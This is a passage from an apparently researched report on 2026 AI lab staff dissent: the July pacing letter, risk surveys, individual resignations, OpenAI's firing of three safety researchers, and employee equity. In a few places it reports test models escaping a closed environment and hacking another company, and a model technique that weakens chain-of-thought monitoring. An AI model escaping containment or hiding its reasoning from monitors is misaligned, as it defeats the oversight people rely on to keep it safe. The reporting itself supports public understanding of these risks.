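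A clear red line did not lead staff to resign together either. When Google signed its contract, everyone who opposed it had the same event and the same reason to act on at the same time, unlike in the disputes over safety frameworks. The two employees known to have left over the contract wrote separate accounts and gave partly different reasons. As far as is publicly known, neither account describes a plan to leave with anyone else.

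## The July 2026 letter for a slower pace, and what staff believe

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of competing labs published a letter about slowing AI development. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its test models had escaped from a closed environment and hacked another company. The letter had nearly twice as many signatures as the April protest against Google's classified contract, and some signers run the labs. But the signers made no demand of any employer and didn't threaten to leave.

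### What the signers asked for

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) said that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. Its signers argued that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world has no tools for slowing everyone at once. They asked the American government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" needed to do so.

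The signers asked for a way to slow AI development without saying that anyone should use it yet. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, admired the drafting for this reason. The signers separated preparing to intervene from intervening, wrote of "pacing" instead of a pause, and didn't spell out the worst dangers, so people could sign without holding any particular view of the risk.

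The letter had 1,134 signers at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. A few days later, Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, quoted a total of 1,324. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a copy of the launch-day list, the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) counted 533 signers from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The other 18 worked at companies such as Thinking Machines and Microsoft.

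Nearly half the signers came from Anthropic, which is far smaller than Google. Google's 191 signers were less than a third of the number who had opposed the classified contract three months earlier. OpenAI's 330 were fewer than half as many as had signed for Altman's return in 2023, when the company was smaller. The comparison is rough because the list kept growing after the first day, but it suggests that a general appeal about the pace of AI attracts fewer people than a dispute over one decision.

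The signers were unusually senior for a staff petition. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, they included Dario Amodei and four of his co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Nicholas Joseph, who leads the team that trains the base models behind Claude, also signed. Support extended beyond safety researchers to recruiters, sales staff and a network engineer. Almost a quarter of the signers, 267 people, withheld their names, even though some of their bosses had signed openly.

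Two employers quickly agreed with the signatories. OpenAI said it hoped to contribute to such work, and Anthropic said it was glad to see broad agreement, according to Gold's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). Meta declined to comment and Google didn't immediately reply. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the letter. Altman said that OpenAI had also helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The letter was therefore partly a statement by managers, and the number of signatures is weak evidence of how many employees would oppose their managers.

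### Why the letter gave no occasion to resign

A threat to resign works when it is made to someone who can grant the demand. OpenAI's board could bring back Altman, and Google's managers could have turned down the Pentagon, but no lab can create an international system for slowing AI. The signers addressed the American government, which has little reason to care whether an engineer leaves Anthropic.

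The signers' argument also gives employees a reason to stay. Anthropic made much the same argument in February when it narrowed its promise to pause, and an employee who accepts it won't much blame their own employer for carrying on. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, holds something close to the opposite view. He thinks companies exaggerate how much of the problem is coordination, and he told Reuters that they could simply stop, according to Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech article on the views of lab insiders. Employees who agreed with Irving could demand that their own lab stop, and resign if it refused.

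The letter also contains no term that a lab could break. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra on 28 August, exactly a month after the letter appeared. Pachocki had signed the letter and has said that he favours voluntary steps to slow down. But OpenAI didn't go back on anything it had endorsed, because the signers had asked for the means to slow down later. A letter asking each lab not to begin a larger model until outsiders had checked its safeguards would have given staff a clear breach to object to. It would probably also have lost the executives' signatures, and perhaps many others.

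Staff also had some evidence that arguing from inside was working. OpenAI's researchers told Curi that they had helped move the company from resisting regulation to working with lawmakers. OpenAI backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, very late, a bill in California on independent audits. Greg Brockman dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the technology and how fast it is advancing ultimately drive the company's policy, and Curi's sources added that executives were also responding to a political backlash. The researchers may be overstating their part, but people who believe they changed the company's position have less reason to leave.

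At least one signer left anyway. Jacob Coxon's name is on the launch-day list, six weeks before he resigned from Anthropic.

### No survey of lab staff, and a survey of researchers

Nobody appears to have published a representative survey of lab employees' views on how dangerous AI is. The closest is an anonymous questionnaire from AIWI, a nonprofit that works on legal protection for AI employees. It is open to staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It covers what stops people from speaking up and how companies handle the concerns employees raise, but not how dangerous employees think AI is. AIWI doesn't record who answers, so it relies on careful recruitment and insider trivia to keep out impostors. Its founder, Karl Koch, discussed earlier research on barriers to speaking up in The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*.

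The best numbers come from a wider group, the AI researchers whom the research organisation AI Impacts surveyed in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes the AI Impacts survey as the largest of its kind, with thousands of respondents who had written papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The latest round took place in December 2024, but the results came out only in September 2026. Smartmania reported that 1,489 people answered the question about human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was a 10% chance, and the mean was 18% because a minority gave very high figures. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reports that a quarter of the respondents put the chance at 1% or less and another quarter at 25% or more, and concludes that the field can't agree on anything.

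These figures have several weaknesses as a guide to the labs:

- Many of the respondents don't work at a frontier lab, and the published figures don't isolate those who do.
- Only about a tenth of the people approached replied. Those who did may worry more than the rest, or less.
- The answers predate nearly two years of rapid progress and the 2026 incidents in which AI models broke into real companies.
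- The answers depend on the wording. In the 2022 round, the typical respondent gave 5% for extinction or something similarly severe, but 10% when the question specified that humans had lost control of the AI. A disaster with one particular cause can't be likelier than a disaster from any cause, so at least some people were guessing.

In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, said he declined to take part in the survey because many of its questions assume an existential threat. AI Impacts has since defended its methods, and wrote in its *FAQ* that misunderstandings had made the survey look less credible than it is.

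However, RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that only 3% of researchers named existential risk when asked an open question about what worried them most about AI. The share was the same in industry as in universities. More mentioned controlling future systems, and many more worried about how people use AI once it leaves the lab. The two surveys are compatible, because someone can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about fraud or surveillance. But such a person seems unlikely to resign over extinction.

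### How large the risk is

Lab employees who give a number in public usually give a high one. Evan Hubinger, who publicly agreed with Coxon, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind says at least 10%, a figure he called "ridiculously high" in The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Irving, who no longer works at either lab, says about 50%. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Marcus Williams of OpenAI says 70% within three years, but only if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Irving's figure has no time limit, so the numbers aren't directly comparable.

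People who think the risk is small have less reason to say so, and they are harder to find among current staff. Some of the 70 comments on the letter come close to that view, including three from people who signed it. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic wrote that he didn't believe the current pace was dangerous yet, though he thought automated research could make it so. Nate Kratzer, a data scientist at Meta, thinks good outcomes are the most likely but that the chance of catastrophe is worth taking seriously. An anonymous colleague of his thought people had exaggerated the most advanced models' hacking skills, and worried about more ordinary attacks on hospitals. Another signatory, Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, an operations manager at Anthropic, called building smarter-than-human AI without international controls "insane and suicidal".

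Interviews have a similar bias. The nonprofit Palisade Research released video interviews with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, including Nanda and Irving. Its staff found people through their own contacts. They admit that safety teams are over-represented and that those who agreed to take part mostly had something to say. One interviewee, Mary Phuong of DeepMind, encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because a lab pays her salary. Alarming statements from lab staff can also promote the technology by making it sound powerful.

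Concern about safety may also vary by lab and by rank. Coxon wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", whereas Anthropic's understood them well. Samuel Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic, wrote that the more senior an employee is, the more concerned they are. If Marks is right, worried staff have bosses who are worried too, so fear of the technology alone gives them no reason to quarrel with management. Both men were generalising from their own experience, and Marks said he was speaking only for himself.

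A few people at the labs don't regard the end of human control as a catastrophe. The journalist Jasmine Sun, who talks to AI researchers off the record, recalled in an interview that one of them thought superintelligent AIs would deserve the future more than people do. She doesn't think this view is common inside the labs, according to Zershaaneh Qureshi, who introduced the interview.

### Whether one's own company lowers the risk

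A safety researcher can think their company does harm and still believe their own job does good. Swante Scholz, who works at Google, wrote in his comment on the letter that he worried his company was contributing to a race that made catastrophe much more likely. Nanda, also at Google, told Palisade that he would leave if he didn't think his own work directly reduced the risks. The two positions are compatible, since Nanda was talking about his work and not about Google as a whole.

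Other signers criticised the whole industry without singling out an employer. Jon Wolverton, an engineer at Google, wrote that competition leads all the labs to minimise their work on catastrophic risks. Grace Atwood of Anthropic wrote that safety gets well-meaning but brief attention before everyone returns to the race. Neither wrote that another lab would handle things better, so their complaints give staff no reason to switch labs.

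This disagreement is the least documented. No survey seems to have asked staff whether they think their own lab reduces the danger, and an employee who thinks it doesn't would be unwise to write that under their own name.

### What to do about it

The letter's signers made the same request but differed widely on what might follow it. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, wrote that the world may soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban on AI development. David Clyde, who works on training OpenAI's models, was afraid of every future he could see without a negotiated slowdown soon. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and could do more harm than good, but he signed because he thought a planned attempt would be better than a panicked one.

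They also disagreed about who should act. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic wants binding regulation now, whereas John Schulman would like the labs to start designing their own arrangements before the government gets involved. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI called his endorsement conflicted because he is deeply wary of what governments might do with the technology. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines warned that many plans for a pause would hand control of AI to a few people. Michael Thiessen of Google wants to work with China, while Alex Zhao of OpenAI sees an arms race with China as the main threat. An anonymous OpenAI employee wanted an international effort that no single country controlled, although the letter was addressed to Washington.

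Experts agree more readily on other safety measures than on slowing down. In 2023, GovAI's *New Survey* reported broad agreement on many safety practices among 51 experts from labs, universities and civil society, though GovAI had chosen whom to ask. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

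Staff worried enough to speak disagree most about the remedy. Their estimates of the risk vary a great deal, but someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% and someone who puts it at 70% can both think the present course unacceptable. A reader of Hanania's post similarly argued that a 2% chance and a 17% chance would call for much the same policy. We can't tell from the evidence which disagreement is widest across the whole workforce. Most employees signed nothing, and if they are as divided as the researchers AI Impacts surveyed, many put the risk at 1% or less.

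Lab staff don't appear to have organised a rival petition, but that is weak evidence of agreement, because few people would bother to campaign against having the option to slow down. A joint resignation would need a more specific demand. Dylan Moore, who works on robotics at OpenAI, wrote in his comment that the United States should keep its lead and avoid slowing down while its competitors advance. He and Carroll work for the same company and signed the same letter, but they would struggle to agree on what a joint resignation letter should demand.

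## Resignations and firings in 2026

The people who resigned over safety in 2026 disagreed as much as the signers of the July letter had. One was troubled by advertisements in ChatGPT, another feared that AI might kill everyone, and a third wanted the labs to learn from the people who run airports and nuclear plants. They also left on different dates. In October OpenAI fired three safety researchers at the same hour, which gave their colleagues a shared grievance and an obvious moment to act on it.

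### February

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, resigned on 9 February. According to *AI researchers resign from Anthropic and OpenAI citing safety concerns*, he wrote that the world was in peril from several connected crises, including AI and bioweapons, and that he would study poetry. PC Gamer's *Anthropic AI's safety lead quits with epic vaguepost* mocked the letter for its footnotes and for citing a book about a new mythology of love. In the same week, OpenAI researcher Zoë Hitzig wrote in a New York Times essay that she had resigned on the day the company began testing advertisements in ChatGPT.

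Sharma and Hitzig worked for different companies and had different complaints, though *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) treated the week's departures as a single story about researchers walking away from the labs. Sharma left two weeks before Anthropic narrowed its promise to pause. He may have known the change was coming, but the press accounts of his letter don't mention it.

### Jacob Coxon

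Jacob Coxon's resignation in September drew far more attention. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then on Anthropic's pretraining team, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026). Pretraining produces the base model from which a lab makes its products. Coxon's work was therefore more essential to a lab than that of the safety researchers who had resigned before him, although a lab can absorb the loss of one researcher.

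He announced his decision in posts on X on 7 or 8 September (press reports disagree about the day). His main fear was recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system automatically makes itself more capable. He expected that AI systems could soon hack anything and acquire real power and resources. He also wrote that some of the people building AI think it could threaten human life by the end of the decade.

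He said neither company was acting responsibly. He thought OpenAI's staff hadn't absorbed what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff had but were still "locked in a race to get there first", Nolan reported, because they believed no rival would be as careful. If he is right, understanding the danger isn't enough to make a company slow down, and moving from OpenAI to Anthropic, as he had done, doesn't solve the problem. Unlike the researchers who left OpenAI in 2020, he didn't name a better lab to join or propose to start one.

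The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with Coxon and said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, though he had already been calling for regulation. Coxon's timing helped, because OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that summer that their models had broken into real computer systems, and both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. In answer to any suspicion that he was advertising the technology by making it sound powerful, Coxon told Axios that he had left before any of his shares vested, and so had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation".

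### The colleagues who agreed with him and stayed

Two team leaders at Anthropic backed Coxon in public and kept their jobs. Curi later wrote of "several" such colleagues, but Nolan names only Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. He wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to get one. Marks, who runs the company's Cognitive Oversight team, wrote that researchers couldn't reliably align such systems and could only nudge them towards behaving better.

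In Nolan's account, neither man gave a personal reason for staying. Marks did say that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and the fear that less responsible competitors would get ahead, and an employee who shares that fear might stay for the same reason. Hubinger's admission could be a reason to stay or to leave. An alignment scientist who thinks his company has no plan may feel that it badly needs him, or he may conclude that he is helping a company that ought to stop.

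Their public agreement may have given others less reason to leave. At OpenAI before 2024, people who wanted to warn the public usually had to resign first, and then risk their shares. At Anthropic in September 2026, two managers wrote that their industry might cause human extinction, and neither is reported to have suffered for it. An employee whose main aim is to inform the public could reasonably do the same and keep their salary. Coxon's warning probably drew more attention than theirs, though, because he had given something up to make it.

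No colleague appears to have resigned publicly in support of Coxon. Another former Anthropic employee, Shaya Zarkesh, spoke out that autumn. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, published on 26 November, Zarkesh (2026) wrote that he had quit about three months earlier, so he left slightly before Coxon or at about the same time. He had joined in October 2024, worked on training models to operate computers, and risen to lead a team that built research infrastructure. Two people on the technical side of Anthropic therefore left within weeks of each other over related worries, with no public sign that they had planned it together. Coxon's departure became public at once, but the public did not learn of Zarkesh's for nearly three months.

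Zarkesh left partly because he was no longer confident that the world was better off with Anthropic in it. He argued that if Anthropic is more likely than its rivals to do good, there is an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, which makes compromises on safety easier to excuse. He was disturbed by how strong a case the company needed before it would make a decision that might leave it behind. He thought few people had changed their minds as he had because few people leave Anthropic. His doubts began while he worked there and grew much stronger after hundreds of conversations with people outside the company.

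The letter ended mildly. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈*, a Chinese article based on a Business Insider report, Zarkesh said Anthropic's distrust of other labs had turned potential allies into enemies, and he wanted Dario Amodei and Sam Altman to spend more time talking. He praised the company's research and the sacrifices it had made for safety. He asked his former colleagues to get out and talk to other people in the industry, but did not ask them to resign.

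Sukheja reported in *Anthropic CEO says he asks new hires to tell rival companies* that Anthropic had about 5,300 employees, according to its filing for a public share sale. Even if another nine people had quietly left for similar reasons for each of Sharma, Coxon and Zarkesh, the total of 30 would be under 1% of the staff.

### David Robinson

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI at the start of October and explained why in an Atlantic essay, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". After three and a half years, he was one of the company's longest-serving employees. He had led the drafting of its current Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches. Zvi Mowshowitz describes him as the lead writer of the report on Astra.

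Robinson had helped write OpenAI's red lines, but his main complaint was about the culture of AI labs, not a breach of those lines. He agreed with others who had left that the companies weren't careful enough, and argued that "we need to look deeper than specific rules or new laws." He wrote that labs should run like nuclear plants or busy airports, with layers of backup so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. As far as he knew, none of his colleagues at OpenAI had experience in aircraft or reactor safety. He also wanted new science to ensure, before anyone builds significantly more capable systems, that models make safe choices when nobody is watching.

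Robinson resigned without a red line, which counts against the idea that vague red lines are the main obstacle to leaving. But a complaint about culture is a poor basis for a joint departure, because colleagues on different teams experience a company's culture differently and it rarely gets worse on a particular day.

Readers also disagreed about how worried Robinson was. Mowshowitz thinks Robinson's worries are mostly ordinary ones and that he underestimates superintelligence, whereas Business Today reported Robinson's warning that AI systems could, in an extreme scenario, threaten humanity's survival. Coxon and Robinson resigned within a month of each other, but they might have struggled to write a joint letter, because better engineering practice would address much of Robinson's complaint and almost none of Coxon's.

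OpenAI's remaining staff debated the essay openly. Joshua Achiam, its chief futurist, wrote that Robinson's criticism was substantial and correct at its core, and that safety practices which had worked a year earlier were no longer enough. An employee who posts as roon defended iterative deployment, the company's policy of releasing models step by step and learning from how people use them. Miles Brundage, who left in 2024, regretted helping to spread that idea because he thought it had become an excuse for sloppiness.

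Robinson called the resignation essay "something of a cliché" and said he was joining a parade of former colleagues. By October the departures had themselves become news, and New York Magazine ran a cover feature of exit interviews with people who had left OpenAI and Anthropic. Mowshowitz presented the feature as part of a preference cascade, in which people reveal private opinions once they see others do so. Sky News Arabia's *باحث سابق في غوغل يحذر من خطر جائحة بالذكاء الاصطناعي* describes a later Australian television programme in which Robinson appeared alongside Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June. People who resigned alone do find one another afterwards, but by then they can no longer threaten to resign together.

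### The October firings

OpenAI dismissed three safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, on 1 October. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the July attack in which OpenAI's test agents hacked the company Hugging Face. Wang had co-led a programme on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. The three said she had coined the term "pacing", which the July letter made popular.

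The trouble began on 1 September, when The Information, a technology news site, reported security concerns about a technique used in the model Astra. Reasoning models usually write out their working as text, called a chain of thought, which safety staff can read for signs of misbehaviour. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* identified the disputed technique as "opaque recurrence", which could make it harder to monitor how the model handles a request. Korbak and Balesni had been lead authors of a paper, with contributors from across the industry, that argued for keeping chains of thought readable.

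OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak. A Wall Street Journal investigation, republished by the Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, reported that the company suspected the three of passing details of its model designs to an outside safety researcher. In September its security staff called them in and asked for access to their personal phones. The staff saw that some of the three had set their chats with the researcher on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to delete automatically. A week later OpenAI called all three to separate meetings at 2 p.m. and fired them.

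They say that the company gave each of them a different reason, and none in writing.

- Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the nonprofit that OpenAI asked to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He said OpenAI told him it was firing him over the way he had communicated with METR, without saying what he had done wrong. He believes the real reason was that he had warned for months that the company was losing its ability to monitor what its agents think.
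- Balesni said OpenAI told him that he talked too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking trade secrets. He denies it. He had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable, and says board members and senior executives knew about this.
- Wang said OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. The company had given her that access for recruiting, and she had asked the IT department to remove it, without success. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she says, she reported it within minutes.

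Forlini's (2026) *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* reported that OpenAI had found a pattern of misconduct and didn't link the dismissals to METR, which conflicts with what Korbak says he was told. On 9 October, OpenAI's research leaders wrote that the investigation had uncovered a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter they published", and that the decisions had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* printed the full statement, which doesn't describe the breach. The company said it generally keeps employment matters private.

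Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI fired the three researchers over a leak or because managers wanted to be rid of them. Anyone looking for a leak would start with the people who talked most to outsiders, and a careful security researcher might use disappearing messages just as a leaker would. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Mowshowitz accepted that OpenAI might have good reasons it couldn't share, but thought its record justified scepticism. In April 2024 it had fired another researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, over an alleged leak. Aschenbrenner says he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, and that the real reason was his warning to the board about security. Even Balesni was unsure of the motive in 2026. He half hoped it was a botched investigation combined with paranoia and lack of sleep after a difficult summer.

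### What colleagues did, and the effect on organising

On 8 October Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They asked the company to stop making its models harder to monitor, to let researchers keep talking openly to outside experts, and to keep its promise to bring in outside auditors. They didn't ask for their jobs back. They urged their former colleagues to keep holding OpenAI to its mission, and ended with the slogan of November 2023, "OpenAI is nothing without its people".

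In 2023 that slogan had accompanied a threat by almost the whole staff to leave, but this time nobody appears to have threatened anything. Wang wrote that "unless the employees take a stand now", she feared that OpenAI would push out others in the same way, but she didn't say what the stand should be. Staff discussed the case internally, and a research leader sent round a memo strongly agreeing with the letter's recommendations. According to Mowshowitz, nobody at OpenAI had commented publicly when he wrote. Pamela Mishkin, a former employee, publicly warned people at every lab that a company could fire them at any moment and go back on its commitments about how it used their work. Girish Sastry, another former employee, accused OpenAI of giving vague explanations and waiting for the story to fade.

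When the American government fired the head of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, senior officials left with her. The October firings at OpenAI could have prompted similar departures, but staff there knew much less about what had happened. Some may have believed the company, since a lab that competes on secret designs has to punish real leaks. Others may have been afraid. Wang wrote on X that she worried employees would be too frightened to tell auditors what was really going on. Korbak and colleagues wrote that if conduct that was normal in September could cost people their jobs in October, everyone had to guess what was allowed.

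Almost all the evidence that the firings silenced people comes from the three who were fired, and there is some evidence against it. Achiam endorsed Robinson's criticism of OpenAI at least two days afterwards. Before the firings, staff had been remarkably free to speak. Balesni had posted, while working at OpenAI, that he thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans, and Korbak had written that he was unhappy with much of what the company did and very happy to be allowed to say so. Criticising OpenAI in public probably remained fairly safe after the firings.

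A group that plans to resign together has to talk privately before managers find out, as Anthropic's founders did in 2020. OpenAI's staff now know that the company may ask to see their personal phones and treat disappearing chats as suspicious. Nothing suggests that the three were planning a walkout, but someone planning one would use the same tools and have more reason than before to expect an investigation. The company also lost some of its most active organisers. Wang had signed the July letter and helped to inspire it, and Balesni was building the kind of agreements between labs that a cross-company protest would need.

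### What staff won without a joint exit

Since September the labs have given some ground on things their staff wanted. The evidence that staff caused the changes varies a good deal.

The most important is OpenAI's promise to admit embedded evaluators, outside specialists who work inside a lab with access similar to an employee's. Altman made the promise on 12 September, following Anthropic, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. It came within a week of Coxon's posts, and in 2024 the signers of the Right to Warn letter had asked for a way to raise concerns with independent experts. But OpenAI had other reasons to act. Its agents had hacked another company, two safety nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, had already published a critical report on the attack, and Anthropic had just made the same commitment. Staff pressure probably helped,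 but the hack could explain the promise without it.

By late October Anthropic had agreed to give METR's staff access to its offices, internal tools and systems, but had told its employees not to share some information with them, including model architectures. Korbak and Balesni were most worried about certain model architectures, so Anthropic's version of embedded evaluation leaves out the subject they most wanted outsiders to scrutinize. OpenAI had run a pilot with METR and Redwood, and METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings METR could share. The people at OpenAI who had worked most closely with METR had left.

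Greg Brockman's cancelled $25 million donation is the most specific concession. Curi reports that the researchers criticized the political group and that the donation was cancelled, without saying that one caused the other, but few other people had both a reason to object and the ability to make Brockman's working life unpleasant. Another possible reason is that OpenAI was preparing to go public, and a public company's president might avoid political spending during a backlash against AI.

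OpenAI's support for the Illinois and California bills is harder to attribute, since the researchers and the company explain it differently. A source close to the Trump administration complained to Curi that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI as a leader on policy. The complaint is useful because the source had no wish to flatter the researchers, though an administration that dislikes a company's position may find it convenient to blame the staff. A White House official described OpenAI as an incredible partner. Even if staff did change OpenAI's position, supporting a bill requires little of a lab until the bill becomes law.

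According to IT之家, Amodei announced on 2 December that Anthropic would take several measures to slow the development of its next generation of models, for safety reasons. Of the changes listed here, this comes closest to what Coxon wanted. Zarkesh's letter was in the news at the time, but it is unlikely to have prompted the measures, since they would have taken more than a day to plan. Hubinger, Marks and others may have argued for them inside the company, but there is no public evidence either way.

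### Whether such gains keep people in their jobs

An OpenAI investor told Curi that AI chief executives must prioritise safety and embrace regulation if they want to keep their best researchers. On this view, managers listen to a complaint because the person complaining could resign, so Hirschman's exit and voice work together. The prospect of losing a few scarce researchers one by one may be enough to win concessions without the threat of a mass walkout, and each concession gives the less angry members of any group that might resign together a reason to wait.

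In their letter, the three researchers OpenAI fired counted the Hugging Face investigation and the summer's work with outside auditors among their proudest achievements. People with such achievements have something to lose by leaving, and these three did not resign. After they were fired, they still advised their colleagues to keep up the pressure from inside.

The gains seem to have mattered much less to the people who did resign. Coxon left before the promise of embedded evaluators, and Robinson left after it, in the same week that the cancelled donation became public. Robinson thought that rules and laws didn't address the real problem. Such concessions are probably most likely to keep people who want a specific change and can see it coming. They offer less to someone who objects to the race itself, and until Amodei's announcement in December, none of them had required a lab to train its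 next model more slowly.

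## What staff give up by leaving

Most of the people who stayed at the labs through these disputes had a lot of money at stake, much of it in shares they hadn't yet earned. Outsiders could only guess at the sums until October 2026, when Anthropic published the prospectus required before a company sells shares to the public. The prospectus covers one lab and gives totals, not individual holdings, but it allows a rough estimate of what an employee gives up by resigning.

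### Pay

Anthropic spent $1.711 billion on its staff in the last quarter it reported, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*. That is about $322,000 per employee, nearly two thirds of it in stock. TechRadar warns that this is probably far more than the average worker's pay, because it includes bonuses, benefits and payroll taxes. A few very large pay packages also raise the average. Curi reported that competition for talent in 2025 had pushed offers to the most sought-after researchers into the hundreds of millions of dollars.

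But the figure leaves out much of what staff are earning. Anthropic now pays people in restricted stock units (RSUs), which become shares once certain conditions are met. For most of the units, those conditions were four years of service and the company's stock market listing, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus*. The listing hadn't happened by the end of June 2026, so the company had recorded no cost for these units. The cost still to be recorded was $23.7 billion, or about $4.5 million per employee if divided equally among its 5,300 employees.

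Other employees hold options, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* put the paper value of all outstanding options at $98.2 billion on 30 June, of which $50.1 billion had vested. Holders would lose the unvested $48 billion or so if they quit. The average fixed price was only $2.89, so most of that value probably belongs to people who joined early.

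OpenAI is still private and doesn't publish accounts of this kind, but its staff's holdings must have grown enormously in value. The share sale pending in November 2023 valued the company at about $86 billion, and The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* gives a reported value of $1.25 trillion three years later. The value of each share has grown by a smaller multiple, because the company has issued many new ones.

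### When staff can sell

New employees at Anthropic earn no shares for their first six months. Before the listing, employees with vested shares had to wait for a tender offer to sell them. In one completed in April 2026, current and former employees were among the holders who sold 179.9 million shares at $25.91 each, for about $4.66 billion. Anyone paid only in restricted stock units probably had nothing to sell, because their units hadn't yet become shares.

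Anthropic listed on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share, which valued it at around $1.5 trillion. Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* reports that employees could sell 10% of their shares on the first day and can sell another 35% after the company publishes its first results, early in 2027. After that they must use a trading plan that fixes the number of shares, the price and the date in advance, and many will have to wait 60 days between making the plan and selling. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until the spring.

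These limits give staff little reason to stay. The staged restrictions cover both current and former employees, so people who resign wait as long as those who stay. Mint describes the trading plans as a rule for employees, so leaving may make selling easier. OpenAI, by contrast, could at one time threaten to exclude former employees from future sales.

A person who leaves Anthropic also gives up little formal power. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) creates special shares for employees other than the founders, but these shares give holders a vote on only a few matters and no right to money. The seven founders together control 50.1% of the ordinary votes.

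### An engineer with a four-year grant

Suppose an engineer joined Anthropic in late summer 2025 with a promise of 48,000 shares over four years. Investors were then paying $14.10 a share, adjusted for a later split, according to the German article *Anthropic Aktie*, so the grant was worth $676,800. In this example, the engineer earns 1,000 shares a month, receives the first 6,000 at the end of the sixth month, and keeps any vested shares after leaving. The example excludes tax, later grants, and any shares a new employer might offer.

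| When the engineer leaves | Shares kept | Shares lost | Loss at $14.10 | Loss at $83 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 4 | 0 | 48,000 | $676,800 | $3,984,000 |
| Month 11 | 11,000 | 37,000 | $521,700 | $3,071,000 |
| Month 24 | 24,000 | 24,000 | $338,400 | $1,992,000 |

If new staff had to wait a full year for their first shares, as they do at many American firms, the engineer who left in month 11 would keep none. Staying one more month would be worth 12,000 shares, or nearly $1 million at the listing price. With a six-month wait, that month is worth 1,000 shares. Staff who leave during their first year therefore lose less if the lab shortens the wait.

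The rise in the share price matters more than the vesting schedule. If the price had stayed at $14.10, the cost of leaving would have fallen steadily, halving by month 24. At $83, an engineer who leaves at month 24 gives up nearly three times what the whole grant was worth at the start, and each further month of work earns $83,000 in shares instead of $14,100. A rival lab could offer a new grant, but someone who wants to stop building these systems altogether has no obvious way to replace the money.

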